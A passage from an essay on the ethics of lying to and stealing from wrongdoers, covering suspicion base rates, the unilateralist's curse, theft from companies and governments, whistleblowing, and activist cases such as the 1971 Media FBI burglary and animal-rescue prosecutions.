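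Even people with nothing at stake can react strongly to a suspicion. In *Too Lucky to Be True*, Bortolotti, Soraperra and colleagues let third parties redistribute income between a rich and a poor participant. In one version the difference was due to luck, and in two others the rich participant might have cheated. The mere possibility of cheating considerably changed the third parties' views about what was fair and divided them more sharply. An impartial judge is better than an angry one, but she still needs evidence about the particular person she is judging.

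### Do the excuses come before the theft?

Thieves who say that their victims deserved it may be giving their reasons or making up excuses. In "Techniques of Neutralization" (1957), the American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that most young offenders accept ordinary moral rules but have ways of excusing themselves from them. In one of these, which they called denial of the victim, the offender admits that he did harm but says the other person deserved it, and he sees himself as an avenger punishing a wrongdoer.

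Their examples include theft from a crooked shopkeeper, vandalism of a school to get back at an unfair teacher, attacks on gay men, and attacks on members of minorities who had supposedly got "out of place". The attackers could feel as justified as the thief, even though the shopkeeper may really have cheated his customers and the gay men had done nothing wrong. Feeling that someone deserves it is therefore poor evidence that he does.

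Sykes and Matza thought these excuses usually came before the offence and made it possible. The criminologist Travis Hirschi suggested in 1969 that people might often offend first and find the excuse later, although it could then make the next offence easier. Asking offenders only once can't show which came first, because someone who has already stolen has a motive to believe that his victim deserved it.

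Studies that follow people over time are more informative. In 1994, Robert Agnew used a survey of American teenagers and found that those who accepted excuses for violence were more likely to be violent later, especially if they had delinquent friends. But when Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes reviewed five decades of research in 2005, they found little support for the idea that such excuses start people offending, and thought they were more useful for explaining why people continue. So whether the excuse comes before the offence probably varies, and an excuse invented after one theft can help cause the next.

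Schweitzer and Gibson's results also don't show whether the justification comes before the wish to lie. They found that people who thought the false time sheet was justified were more willing to submit it, but they asked about justification and willingness together, and people may have called the lie justified because they already wanted to tell it. The clerk can ask herself a version of Hirschi's question. If she began to suspect the lender only after she fell behind with her rent, she should get someone else to look at the accounts.

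### Right nine times in ten, and usually wrong

The experiments show fairly well that people are more willing to lie and steal when they feel wronged, but not that they are usually mistaken about having been wronged. The worker with a contract and timesheets is right about her unpaid wages even if she is angry. How often an accuser is wrong depends partly on how good her judgement is and partly on how common the wrong is among the people she might accuse.

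Suppose 5% of lenders cheat, and the clerk suspects 90% of the cheats and clears 90% of the honest lenders. Out of 1,000 lenders, she would correctly suspect 45 of the 50 cheats and wrongly suspect 95 of the 950 honest lenders. Only 45 of her 140 suspects, about a third, would be guilty.

The table shows how this changes if cheating is more or less common.

| Lenders who cheat | Cheats she suspects | Honest lenders she suspects | Share of suspects who are guilty |
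|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Someone who judges guilt correctly 90% of the time can't necessarily be 90% sure that a particular suspect is guilty, because that also depends on how common guilt is. The clerk needed to allow for how rare cheating lenders are before she used a 90% chance of guilt in her calculation about the transfer.

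Assuming she is right 90% of the time is also generous if she relies on her impression of people rather than on documents, which are much better evidence. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment. The participants were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

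A second opinion helps a great deal if it is independent. Suppose a colleague who is also right 90% of the time examines all 140 suspects without knowing what the clerk thinks. The colleague would confirm about 40 of the 45 cheats and wrongly confirm only 9 or 10 of the 95 honest lenders, so about 81% of those they both suspect would be guilty. But if the colleague just takes the clerk's word, the share stays at a third. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users wrongly identified a missing student as one of the bombers. Many people repeated the claim, most of them without any evidence of their own.

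How sure someone needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If you give a false card number to a caller who really works for your bank, you waste a few minutes of his time, so a one-in-three chance that he is a fraudster is enough. The same chance is far too low to justify taking 60,000 from a lender. The householder has the easiest case, because a visitor who carries a knife and demands to know where someone is hiding is rarely innocent, and she can apologise if she misjudges him.

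### Ten clerks who could each move the money

A group will make too many mistakes if any one member can act alone, even when every member is careful and has good motives. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and one landowner, Thomas Austin, did, thinking a few could do little harm. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

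Their model assumes that several people want to act only if acting would do more good than harm, and that each makes an independent estimate. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. The person who acts is likely to be the one with the highest estimate, much as the winner of an auction is likely to have overvalued the prize. If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one of them does is:

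*1 − (1 − p)^N*

Suppose ten clerks can all reach an honest lender's money, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that they should take it. Even if none of them is greedy, angry or biased, the chance that at least one takes it is 65%. With five clerks it would be 41%, and with twenty it would be 88%.

Bostrom and colleagues think people in this position should be more reluctant to act than they would be if nobody else could. They call this the principle of conformity. People could share their evidence, or each could ask, "If everyone else thinks this is a bad idea, do I still think it is a good one?" In one of their examples, someone deciding alone should act whenever her estimate of the benefit is above zero. If four people can act, each should act only if her estimate is at least as large as the typical error.

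The clerks could also agree that none of them will take the money unless at least three have independently decided that taking it is justified. That would cut the chance of robbing an honest lender from 65% to 7%. If the lender really was a cheat and each clerk had a 90% chance of recognizing this, at least three almost certainly would. Requiring all ten to agree would go too far, because they would then act against a real cheat only 35% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in reverse when each member of a group can block a good plan.

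A clerk who plans a secret theft can hardly consult nine colleagues, but she can ask herself why none of them has acted. If they haven't seen the accounts, or are afraid of losing their jobs, she can infer very little from their inaction. But if they have seen what she has seen and think the lender is honest, she should seriously consider that she may have misread the figures.

A good objection is that the principle would have stopped many people who were right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. Some of the most admired people in history acted when nearly everyone around them disapproved. The record may overstate how often such people were right, because we are more likely to remember the ones who were, but a rule that stopped every dissenter from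 acting would still be a bad one.

The objection is much stronger for acts that other people can see and answer. The clerk also acts alone if she sends the lender's records to a regulator or a newspaper, but the lender can reply and someone else can check the figures before anybody loses money. If she moves the 60,000 at night, her mistake may go unnoticed until the cleaner loses her job.

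## What changes when the target is a company or a government?

Suppose the cheating lender is now a company with three directors, forty staff and 1,000 shareholders, instead of one man. A company's losses always fall on somebody, and often on people who had nothing to do with the fraud. The clerk may still find it easier to move the money than before, because no single person will find his wallet empty.

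### Can an institution forfeit its rights?

Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can be morally responsible for its actions because it has its own rules for making decisions. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss groups that reach conclusions most of their members reject. Suppose the lender's three directors agree to sell a loan only if borrowers can understand it and afford it. Anna thinks both are true. Ben thinks borrowers can understand it but can't afford it, and Carl thinks they can afford it but can't understand it. If the directors vote on each question separately, both pass by two to one. The company then sells the loan, although two of the directors think it shouldn't.

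If a company's loan ruins people, the company seems more clearly to blame than any one director. Governments, like companies, make decisions by rules and votes, so they could be to blame in the same way. Some philosophers think only people can be guilty.

This dispute matters less for lying and stealing than one might expect, because nobody can deceive or rob a company without affecting people. Even if the company has forfeited its right to the money, a shareholder or a cleaner may have a complaint. A customer who lies to get a refund from the lender deceives a call-centre worker, who may later have to explain why she paid him.

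Suppose the company is worth 2,000,000, or 2,000 for each of its 1,000 shareholders, and 600,000 of that came from overcharging borrowers. If a court makes the company repay the 600,000, each stake falls to 1,400. That is fair even to shareholders who knew nothing, because they had no right to profit from the fraud. They also bought their shares knowing that the company must pay its debts before it pays them. (Someone who bought her shares last week has a harder time, since she paid honestly for a stake that included the borrowers' money.)

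If thieves then take another 400,000 to punish the company, every shareholder loses a further 400 that the company didn't owe to any borrower. A director who designed the scheme and holds an ordinary stake loses 400 too, and keeps his bonus. So theft is a poor way to punish a company, because each person's loss depends on how much of the company they own, not on what they did.

The owners may also pass the loss on to customers or staff. Dean (2024) points out in *Is it OK to steal during a cost of living crisis?* that supermarkets set their prices to allow for theft, so shoplifters make food more expensive for people who may be struggling more than they are. Suppose a chain with sales of 100 million a year loses 1 million to theft and recovers half of it by raising prices. A family that spends 6,000 a year there would then pay about 30 more. If competition keeps prices down, the chain may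 cut staff hours instead.

When the target is a government, the loss falls on taxpayers or on people who use public services. If 30 million taxpayers share a loss of 60,000, each loses a fifth of a penny. But if the money comes out of one school's budget, the school may lose a teacher. Taxpayers also have less choice than shareholders, who can sell their shares if they dislike what the company does.

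### The "social licence" argument

An article in The Conversation gives a different reason for thinking that theft from a company isn't always wrong. Companies depend on roads, schools and courts, and governments rescue many of them in a crisis. The article argues that a company therefore owes society some overall benefit, and that society tacitly grants it a "social licence" on that understanding. A company that harms society, for instance by cheating on car emissions or mis-selling opioid painkillers, risks losing the licence, and philosophers could then argue that stealing from it is sometimes permissible. The article itself recommends that we use our positions as consumers, workers, shareholders and citizens to put pressure on companies, rather than steal from them.

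Companies plausibly owe something to the societies they operate in, but losing a licence means having to stop doing what it permitted. A restaurant that loses its licence has to close, but its customers still may not take its furniture. If society granted the licence, society also has to withdraw it, through a parliament or a regulator, and one shopper can't do that alone.

The shopper would also have trouble judging whether a company does more good than harm. The article mentions NatWest, a British bank that has tried to show it has a social purpose but was convicted in 2021 of failing to stop money laundering. To decide whether NatWest had kept its licence, she would have to weigh its mortgages and payment services against the crimes it helped to hide.

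Secret theft is not much use as a protest either. The shop can't tell a protester from any other thief, and is likely to respond to both with more cameras and locked cabinets.

Prindle Institute's *Is Shoplifting from Grocery Stores Morally Permissible?* considers a more specific charge, that employers steal from their workers by withholding overtime pay or paying less than the minimum wage. It cites a 2017 report that employers had taken more than $203 million from workers in New York, and a $72.5 million settlement by Home Depot, an American hardware chain. These are serious wrongs, but shoplifting from such employers doesn't repay their workers, even if some people might conclude that the employers deserve the loss. A cheated worker may have a claim of her own, and a starving person may take food whether or not the shop has cheated anybody.

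### Spying on a drug company

Unlike money, information stays with its owner after someone copies it. Fabre thinks a state may spy on a company to protect people's fundamental rights, just as it may spy on armed enemies. In her example, as Parry describes it in his review of *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*, a pharmaceutical company charges an extortionate price for life-saving medicines, and spying would help a developing country negotiate a fair deal.

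Suppose the company demands 400 a dose but has secretly accepted 90 elsewhere. If the country's negotiators learn this, they might get the price down to 100. With a budget of 10 million, they could then treat 100,000 people instead of 25,000. The company would lose some profit but would keep its factories, patent and other property.

An objection to Fabre's argument is that economic spying can hurt many people besides the company. Workers, customers and investors depend on the company, and other businesses depend on them, so the damage can spread far. The country must therefore consider the jobs that might be lost at a lower price and the research the company might abandon. This doesn't rule out learning the price of 90, but it is a strong reason not to give the company's formula to a competitor, who could put it out of business.

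The country should also consider its legal options. International trade rules let a government authorise another manufacturer to make a patented medicine without the patent holder's consent, on certain conditions. If that would get people the medicine in time, spying isn't necessary.

It may also be unclear whether the company is doing wrong. Perhaps it needs to charge some countries 400 a dose to pay for drugs that failed in trials. The lender's borrowers can prove that he broke his contracts with them, but the claim that the company's price is unjust depends on a theory of fair prices that the company will reject.

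### Do officials have a special immunity?

The American philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *When All Else Fails* (2018) that whenever you may deceive, sabotage, attack or kill a private person in defence of yourself or someone else, you may do the same to a government agent who poses the same threat. He calls this the moral parity thesis. Many people think instead that we must put up with injustice from the government that we could resist from a private person. The Libertarian Institute's *The Only Police Reform That Matters* (2022) reprints the passage in which Brennan states his thesis.

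Suppose a man is choking a stranger who has stopped struggling, and you could make him let go by falsely shouting that someone is filming him. Nearly everyone would approve of the lie. Brennan thinks it is no less permissible if the man is a police officer on duty. Kant, by contrast, held in his theory of law that officials have a stronger claim to the truth than private people do.

Brennan applies the thesis widely. According to *Reason*, he thinks people may evade unjust taxes, join the army to sabotage some of its operations, and "find, steal, and publicize certain state secrets". Sepe writes in a review of *When All Else Fails* that Brennan also permits politicians to lie to voters, and judges to lie about what the law says, when this would prevent an injustice.

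Brennan mostly argues against the reasons for giving governments a special immunity. He says that hardly anybody has really agreed to a social contract, that unjust rules create no duty to obey, and that a government too incompetent to do its job has no authority over the people it harms. He concludes that no justification for the immunity remains.

Sepe accepts this conclusion about brutal dictatorships but thinks Brennan is too quick to apply it to democracies. His main reply is that people can often agree on fair procedures even when they can't agree on what is just. If everyone may resist whatever seems unjust to them, the result can be chaos. For example, an officer uses force on a man, one passer-by attacks the officer, and another, who thinks the officer was right, attacks the first. Sepe thinks that over time we should expect more justice from fair procedures that sometimes go wrong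 than from citizens who each act as judge.

He also argues that officials usually have good reasons for doing things that would be wrong for anyone else, such as stopping a stranger or taking property. Brennan grants that we should start by assuming an officer has such a reason. Sepe asks why that assumption isn't enough for immunity. It isn't enough because evidence can defeat it. If you can see that the man has stopped struggling, you have little reason left to trust the officer, but immunity would protect the officer whatever you saw.

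Sepe's point about procedures is much better. Brennan's parity thesis says only that officials are in the same position as everyone else, and a lie to a private person still has to be necessary. In a country with working courts, lying to an official often isn't necessary. For example, you don't need to lie to a bailiff to stop an unlawful eviction if a judge can stop it the same day. But a court can't help the man while he is being choked. So someone can accept the parity thesis and still think that lying to officials in a decent democracy is rarely permissible.

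Letting politicians lie to voters is a different matter. Sepe argues that if everyone thought it right for politicians to lie for a good cause, nobody would have reason to believe anything politicians said. This may be exaggerated, since people can check some claims themselves. But voters need accurate information to judge whether a politician should keep his job, and a politician who lies to them makes himself the judge of his own conduct.

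Judges are a harder case. In 1850 the US Congress passed a law requiring federal officials to return people who had escaped from slavery, even from states where slavery was illegal. Suppose an official hearing such a case could free a man by pretending that the slaveholder's papers were defective. It is very hard to believe he should tell the truth and send the man back. Sepe could accept this, because he doesn't ask anyone to defer to egregious injustice. But Congress was elected, and the people it wronged had no vote, so a government can hold regular elections and still treat some people as badly as a dictatorship would.

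### Delmas on the duty to resist

In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), the political philosopher Candice Delmas defends some of the same conduct without treating the state like a private attacker. She starts from the reasons people usually give for obeying the law: we should support just institutions, do our fair share in schemes that benefit us, help people in danger and respect our fellow citizens. She argues that in an unjust society these same reasons can require us to break the law.

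She calls the wider category principled disobedience. It includes civil disobedience, in which people break the law openly and peacefully and accept the punishment. It also includes what she calls uncivil disobedience, which may be secret, evasive, offensive or even violent. She thinks uncivil disobedience can be justified even in a broadly legitimate democracy, though resisters must still respect other people's basic interests.

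Delmas seems right that openness can't always be required. People who hid escaped slaves could hardly have announced it. But a duty to resist doesn't determine which means are permissible. Someone who ought to oppose an unjust war may have to choose between marching, withholding part of his taxes and stealing documents, and stealing needs a justification that marching doesn't.

### Giving away your own country's secrets

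Fabre thinks a person who reveals her own state's secrets doesn't need a better reason than a foreigner would, even though she also betrays people who trusted her. In Fabre's view, we owe loyalty to our community only while it acts within its rights. She considers a pledge to support an unjust policy as invalid as a pledge to serve a Mafia boss. So if a British person may reveal that the United States is violating people's basic rights, an American may do so too. But Fabre accepts that unjustified treason is worse than the same disclosure by an outsider, and worse still if the traitor is an official.

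She goes further and says that someone who has such information has a duty to disclose it, unless doing so would place too great a burden on them. People who share responsibility for the wrong must accept a greater burden. The disclosure must still be necessary and proportionate.

Parry thinks membership might make disclosure easier to justify. If it is bad for people to become wrongdoers, and we have a special duty to look after our fellow citizens, then we have an extra reason to stop them from doing wrong. The idea is attractive for friends and family, since you would probably try harder to stop your brother from robbing someone than to stop a stranger. It is less convincing for a state, where most citizens don't know what the security services are doing and wouldn't become better people if somebody stopped it.

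Fabre's proportionality condition matters a great deal in practice. A stolen file may reveal an illegal programme on one page and name an informer on the next, and the reasons for publishing the first page don't justify publishing the second.

### A burglary, some loans, hidden cameras and four chickens

On the night of 8 March 1971, eight people broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than 1,000 documents. William Davidon, the physics professor who led them, suspected that the FBI was trying to suppress opposition to the Vietnam War. Bonnie Raines, one of the group, had visited the office beforehand, posing as a student researching careers for women in the FBI. The group sent copies of the documents to newspapers, which reported that the FBI had been spying on students and black activists. One document contained the unfamiliar word COINTELPRO, which led a reporter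 to the FBI's secret programme for disrupting political groups. The FBI never caught the burglars, and several came forward in 2014.

Enric Duran, a Catalan activist, used false information to borrow about 492,000 euros from 39 banks between 2006 and 2008, and he never intended to repay the money. He gave it to groups opposed to capitalism, then published an account of what he had done in a free newspaper. In 2013 he went into hiding instead of standing trial.

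Animal welfare groups send investigators to take jobs on farms and in slaughterhouses and secretly film there. In 2007 an investigator for the Humane Society of the United States filmed workers at a California slaughterhouse using a forklift and electric prods on cows too weak to stand. The government then announced the largest beef recall in the country's history, partly because such cows carry a higher risk of disease.

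Other activists take animals openly, which they call open rescue. In 2017, Wayne Hsiung and Paul Darwin Picklesimer filmed themselves taking two sick piglets from a Utah farm owned by Smithfield, a large pork company. A jury acquitted both men of burglary and theft in 2022, according to Plant Based News' *Animal Rights Activists Found Not Guilty After Rescuing Pigs From Smithfield*. In 2023, Zoe Rosenberg took four chickens from Petaluma Poultry, a California plant owned by Perdue Farms. Fortune's *Gen Z activist gets jail time for liberating chickens from Perdue plant* (2025) says she admitted taking the birds but argued that she had broken no law because she was rescuing them. A jury convicted her in October 2025.

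| Case | Aim | Target | Alternatives | Harm to others | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI office | To find out whether the FBI was suppressing dissent | A government agency | Very few, since the evidence was inside | A risk to people named in the files | Burglars anonymous, documents public |
| Duran's loans | To fund activists and protest against banks | 39 banks | Fundraising and campaigning | Deceived bank staff, and losses for owners or customers | Secret for two years, then announced under his own name |
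| Undercover work on farms | To record cruelty | Farms and slaughterhouses | Inspectors, if they do their job | Deceived colleagues, who may lose their jobs if the plant closes | Investigator hidden, film public |
| Open removal of animals | To save particular animals and gain publicity | Farms and slaughterhouses | Reports and sworn complaints | Stopped production, disease risks, frightened staff | Usually open, though the preparation may be secret |

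The burglary has the best justification. The FBI was keeping its conduct secret from the courts and politicians who might have stopped it, so there was little an outsider could do by legal means. But the burglars didn't know what they would find. If the files had covered only bank robberies, we would probably think them reckless for endangering real investigations. They had some grounds for suspicion, since activists had noticed informers among them, and returning the files without showing them to anyone else would have limited the harm. Still, the decision looks better to us, knowing what the files contained, than it could have looked to them that night.

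Duran's case is much weaker. He objected to the banking system as a whole, and the loans did nothing to stop any particular wrong. He also borrowed on a false promise to repay, which is Kant's example of something that couldn't work if everyone did it. He at least let people argue with him about the scheme by announcing it afterwards, but that didn't repay the loans.

Undercover investigators on farms usually film what they see and take nothing. Live Action used the same method in the clinics, so anyone who approves of one group and condemns the other needs a better reason than sympathy with one group's cause. As with any sting, an investigator should have evidence of cruelty at the particular farm and reason to think inspectors will miss or ignore it. She also has to decide how long to keep filming, because the animals suffer in the meantime. If she goes to the police on the first day, the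 company can blame one bad worker, but if she waits two months, reporting sooner could have prevented much of what she filmed.

### When people disagree about whether the target does wrong

Nobody doubts that a murderer at the door is about to do something wrong, and few people now defend COINTELPRO, but most people eat meat, and many of them see nothing wrong with ordinary farming. Hsiung told the Utah jury that there is "a big difference between stealing and rescue". If animals can't be owned, taking a piglet is no more theft than freeing a slave, but someone who thinks a piglet is property will see taking it as ordinary burglary.

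The law already forbids needless cruelty, so an activist who takes a hen with an untreated broken leg can appeal to a standard that the farmer is supposed to accept. If she takes a healthy hen because she believes it is wrong to raise animals for food, she relies on a view that most of her neighbours reject. That view may be correct, but her opponents have deeply held views too, and she wouldn't want them to steal whenever those views required it.

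In Rosenberg's case, people disagree about the facts as well. The Sonoma County District Attorney's *Zoe Rosenberg Sentenced to 90 Days Jail After Jury Trial Conviction* (2025) says that she claimed the birds had large wounds, bruises and parasites, but that her defence produced no veterinary evidence and photographs of only two birds, which showed none of these problems. Perdue Farms' *Sonoma County Verdict and Sentencing in the Trial of Direct Action Everywhere* (2025) also rejects her claims about the conditions. Davis Vanguard's *Animal Rescuer Zoe Rosenberg Sentenced to 90 Days for Saving Chickens* (2025) reports that, according to her supporters, the judge limited what the jury could hear about earlier findings of cruelty at the company's facilities, and the authorities had repeatedly declined to prosecute the company.

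Both accounts may be true. Earlier findings could explain why Rosenberg expected to find suffering birds, but they can't show that these four were injured. She was in the best position to document any injuries.

The harm also went well beyond the loss of four chickens worth about 24 dollars. According to the district attorney, activists had entered the plant at night, taken business records and put tracking devices on twelve trailers. The day's action shut down the processing line and cost the company more than 100,000 dollars. Protesters went to employees' homes, and two families obtained restraining orders. Those employees hadn't forfeited their right to be left alone at home, and frightening them didn't help the birds.

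### Acquittals, convictions and dropped charges

A jury decides whether the prosecution has proved a particular crime, not whether the activists did right. The Utah acquittal therefore didn't establish a right to take sick piglets, nor did Rosenberg's conviction establish that chickens in slaughterhouses are well treated. The judge sentenced Rosenberg to 90 days in jail, 60 of which she could serve in alternatives such as home confinement, and her lawyers filed a notice of appeal.

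California's courts have looked more closely at whether the activists' acts were necessary. In 2018 Hsiung led several hundred people to Sunrise Farms, an egg producer with about 800,000 hens, where they took several chickens. He had obtained a veterinarian's opinion on footage from the farm and a law professor's written opinion that helping the hens would be lawful. He had also complained to the authorities, who took no action. In 2023 a jury convicted him on three counts from this protest and another at a duck farm.

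In *People v. Hsiung* (Animal Legal & Historical Center, 2026), the appeal court held that Hsiung could not use the defence of necessity. Months of planning showed he wasn't responding to an emergency, and he had never filed a sworn complaint, which would have obliged a magistrate to issue a search warrant.

The court's point about the complaint is the better one morally. If hens are dying every day and nobody will help them, planning the rescue carefully doesn't make it less necessary. But if a sworn complaint would have got officers into the barns, it would have been less harmful and might have helped far more hens.

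Hsiung still won part of his appeal. The court overturned two of his three convictions because the jury should have heard that he honestly believed necessity made his conduct lawful, which bore on whether he had the criminal intent those charges required. The court did not find that his belief was correct. The judges only assumed for the sake of argument that necessity might cover animals, although his lawyer, quoted by Local News Matters, said they had rejected the idea that it never can. Harvard Law School's *Advocates who rescue animals in grave danger should qualify for necessity defense* reports the law professor Kristen Stilt's argument that the defense should cover animals, because California's rule refers to harm to "someone else" without specifying a human.

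*Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026) reports that both sides asked the state's supreme court to review the decision. The attorney general's office complained that a defendant's own moral code could now serve as a defence. In August, the Animal Activist Legal Defense Project announced that the state had dropped the charges (*State Dismisses Charges Against Animal Rights Activist After Appellate Court Reversal*, 2026). That month, Taj Uppal, a Californian lawyer, described how he came to be charged with felony grand theft for taking two sick baby goats from a dairy (Our Hen House, *Rescuing Baby Goats is a Felony?*, 2026).

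Prosecutors can drop a case for reasons unrelated to who was right. Wisconsin prosecutors dropped charges against Hsiung and two others over beagles taken from Ridglan Farms, which breeds dogs for research. One campaigner told Common Dreams that the state was acknowledging a right to rescue suffering animals. But *Why the Ridglan Prosecution Fell Apart*, a post on Hsiung's own blog, The Simple Heart, quotes a prosecutor who said the reason was that the company had begun to receive death threats and attacks on its business. Hsiung suspects that prosecutors feared a public trial, but neither explanation amounts to a finding that the rescue was justified.

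Legislators have also tried to stop undercover filming, with what critics call "ag-gag" laws. Some make it a crime to lie to get into a farm or get a job there, and Missouri requires people who film abuse of farm animals to give the recording to the police within 24 hours. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down Idaho's bans on lying to enter a farm and on secret filming, but upheld its ban on lying to get a job with the intention of harming the business. In 2021 another appeals court upheld Iowa's ban on lying to get into a farm and struck down its ban on lying to get a job there. The judges were deciding how far the US Constitution protects false statements, and a legal lie can still wrong the people who believed it.

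Iowa has prosecuted at least one activist under such a law. According to 97.7 The Bolt's *Charges dropped against animal activist accused of breaking into Iowa Select*, Matthew Johnson wanted to expose how pigs were killed by shutting off a barn's ventilation. The judge rejected a constitutional challenge to the case, but the prosecutor later dropped it.

The Californian judges who rejected Hsiung's necessity defence quoted an earlier ruling on trespassers at a missile factory. According to that ruling, some illegal protests, such as the Underground Railroad, may come to seem necessary, but this judgement "can only be made from a distance, and then not with legal precision." That may be sensible advice for a court, but the burglars in Media had to decide whether to break in before they knew what was in the filing cabinets.
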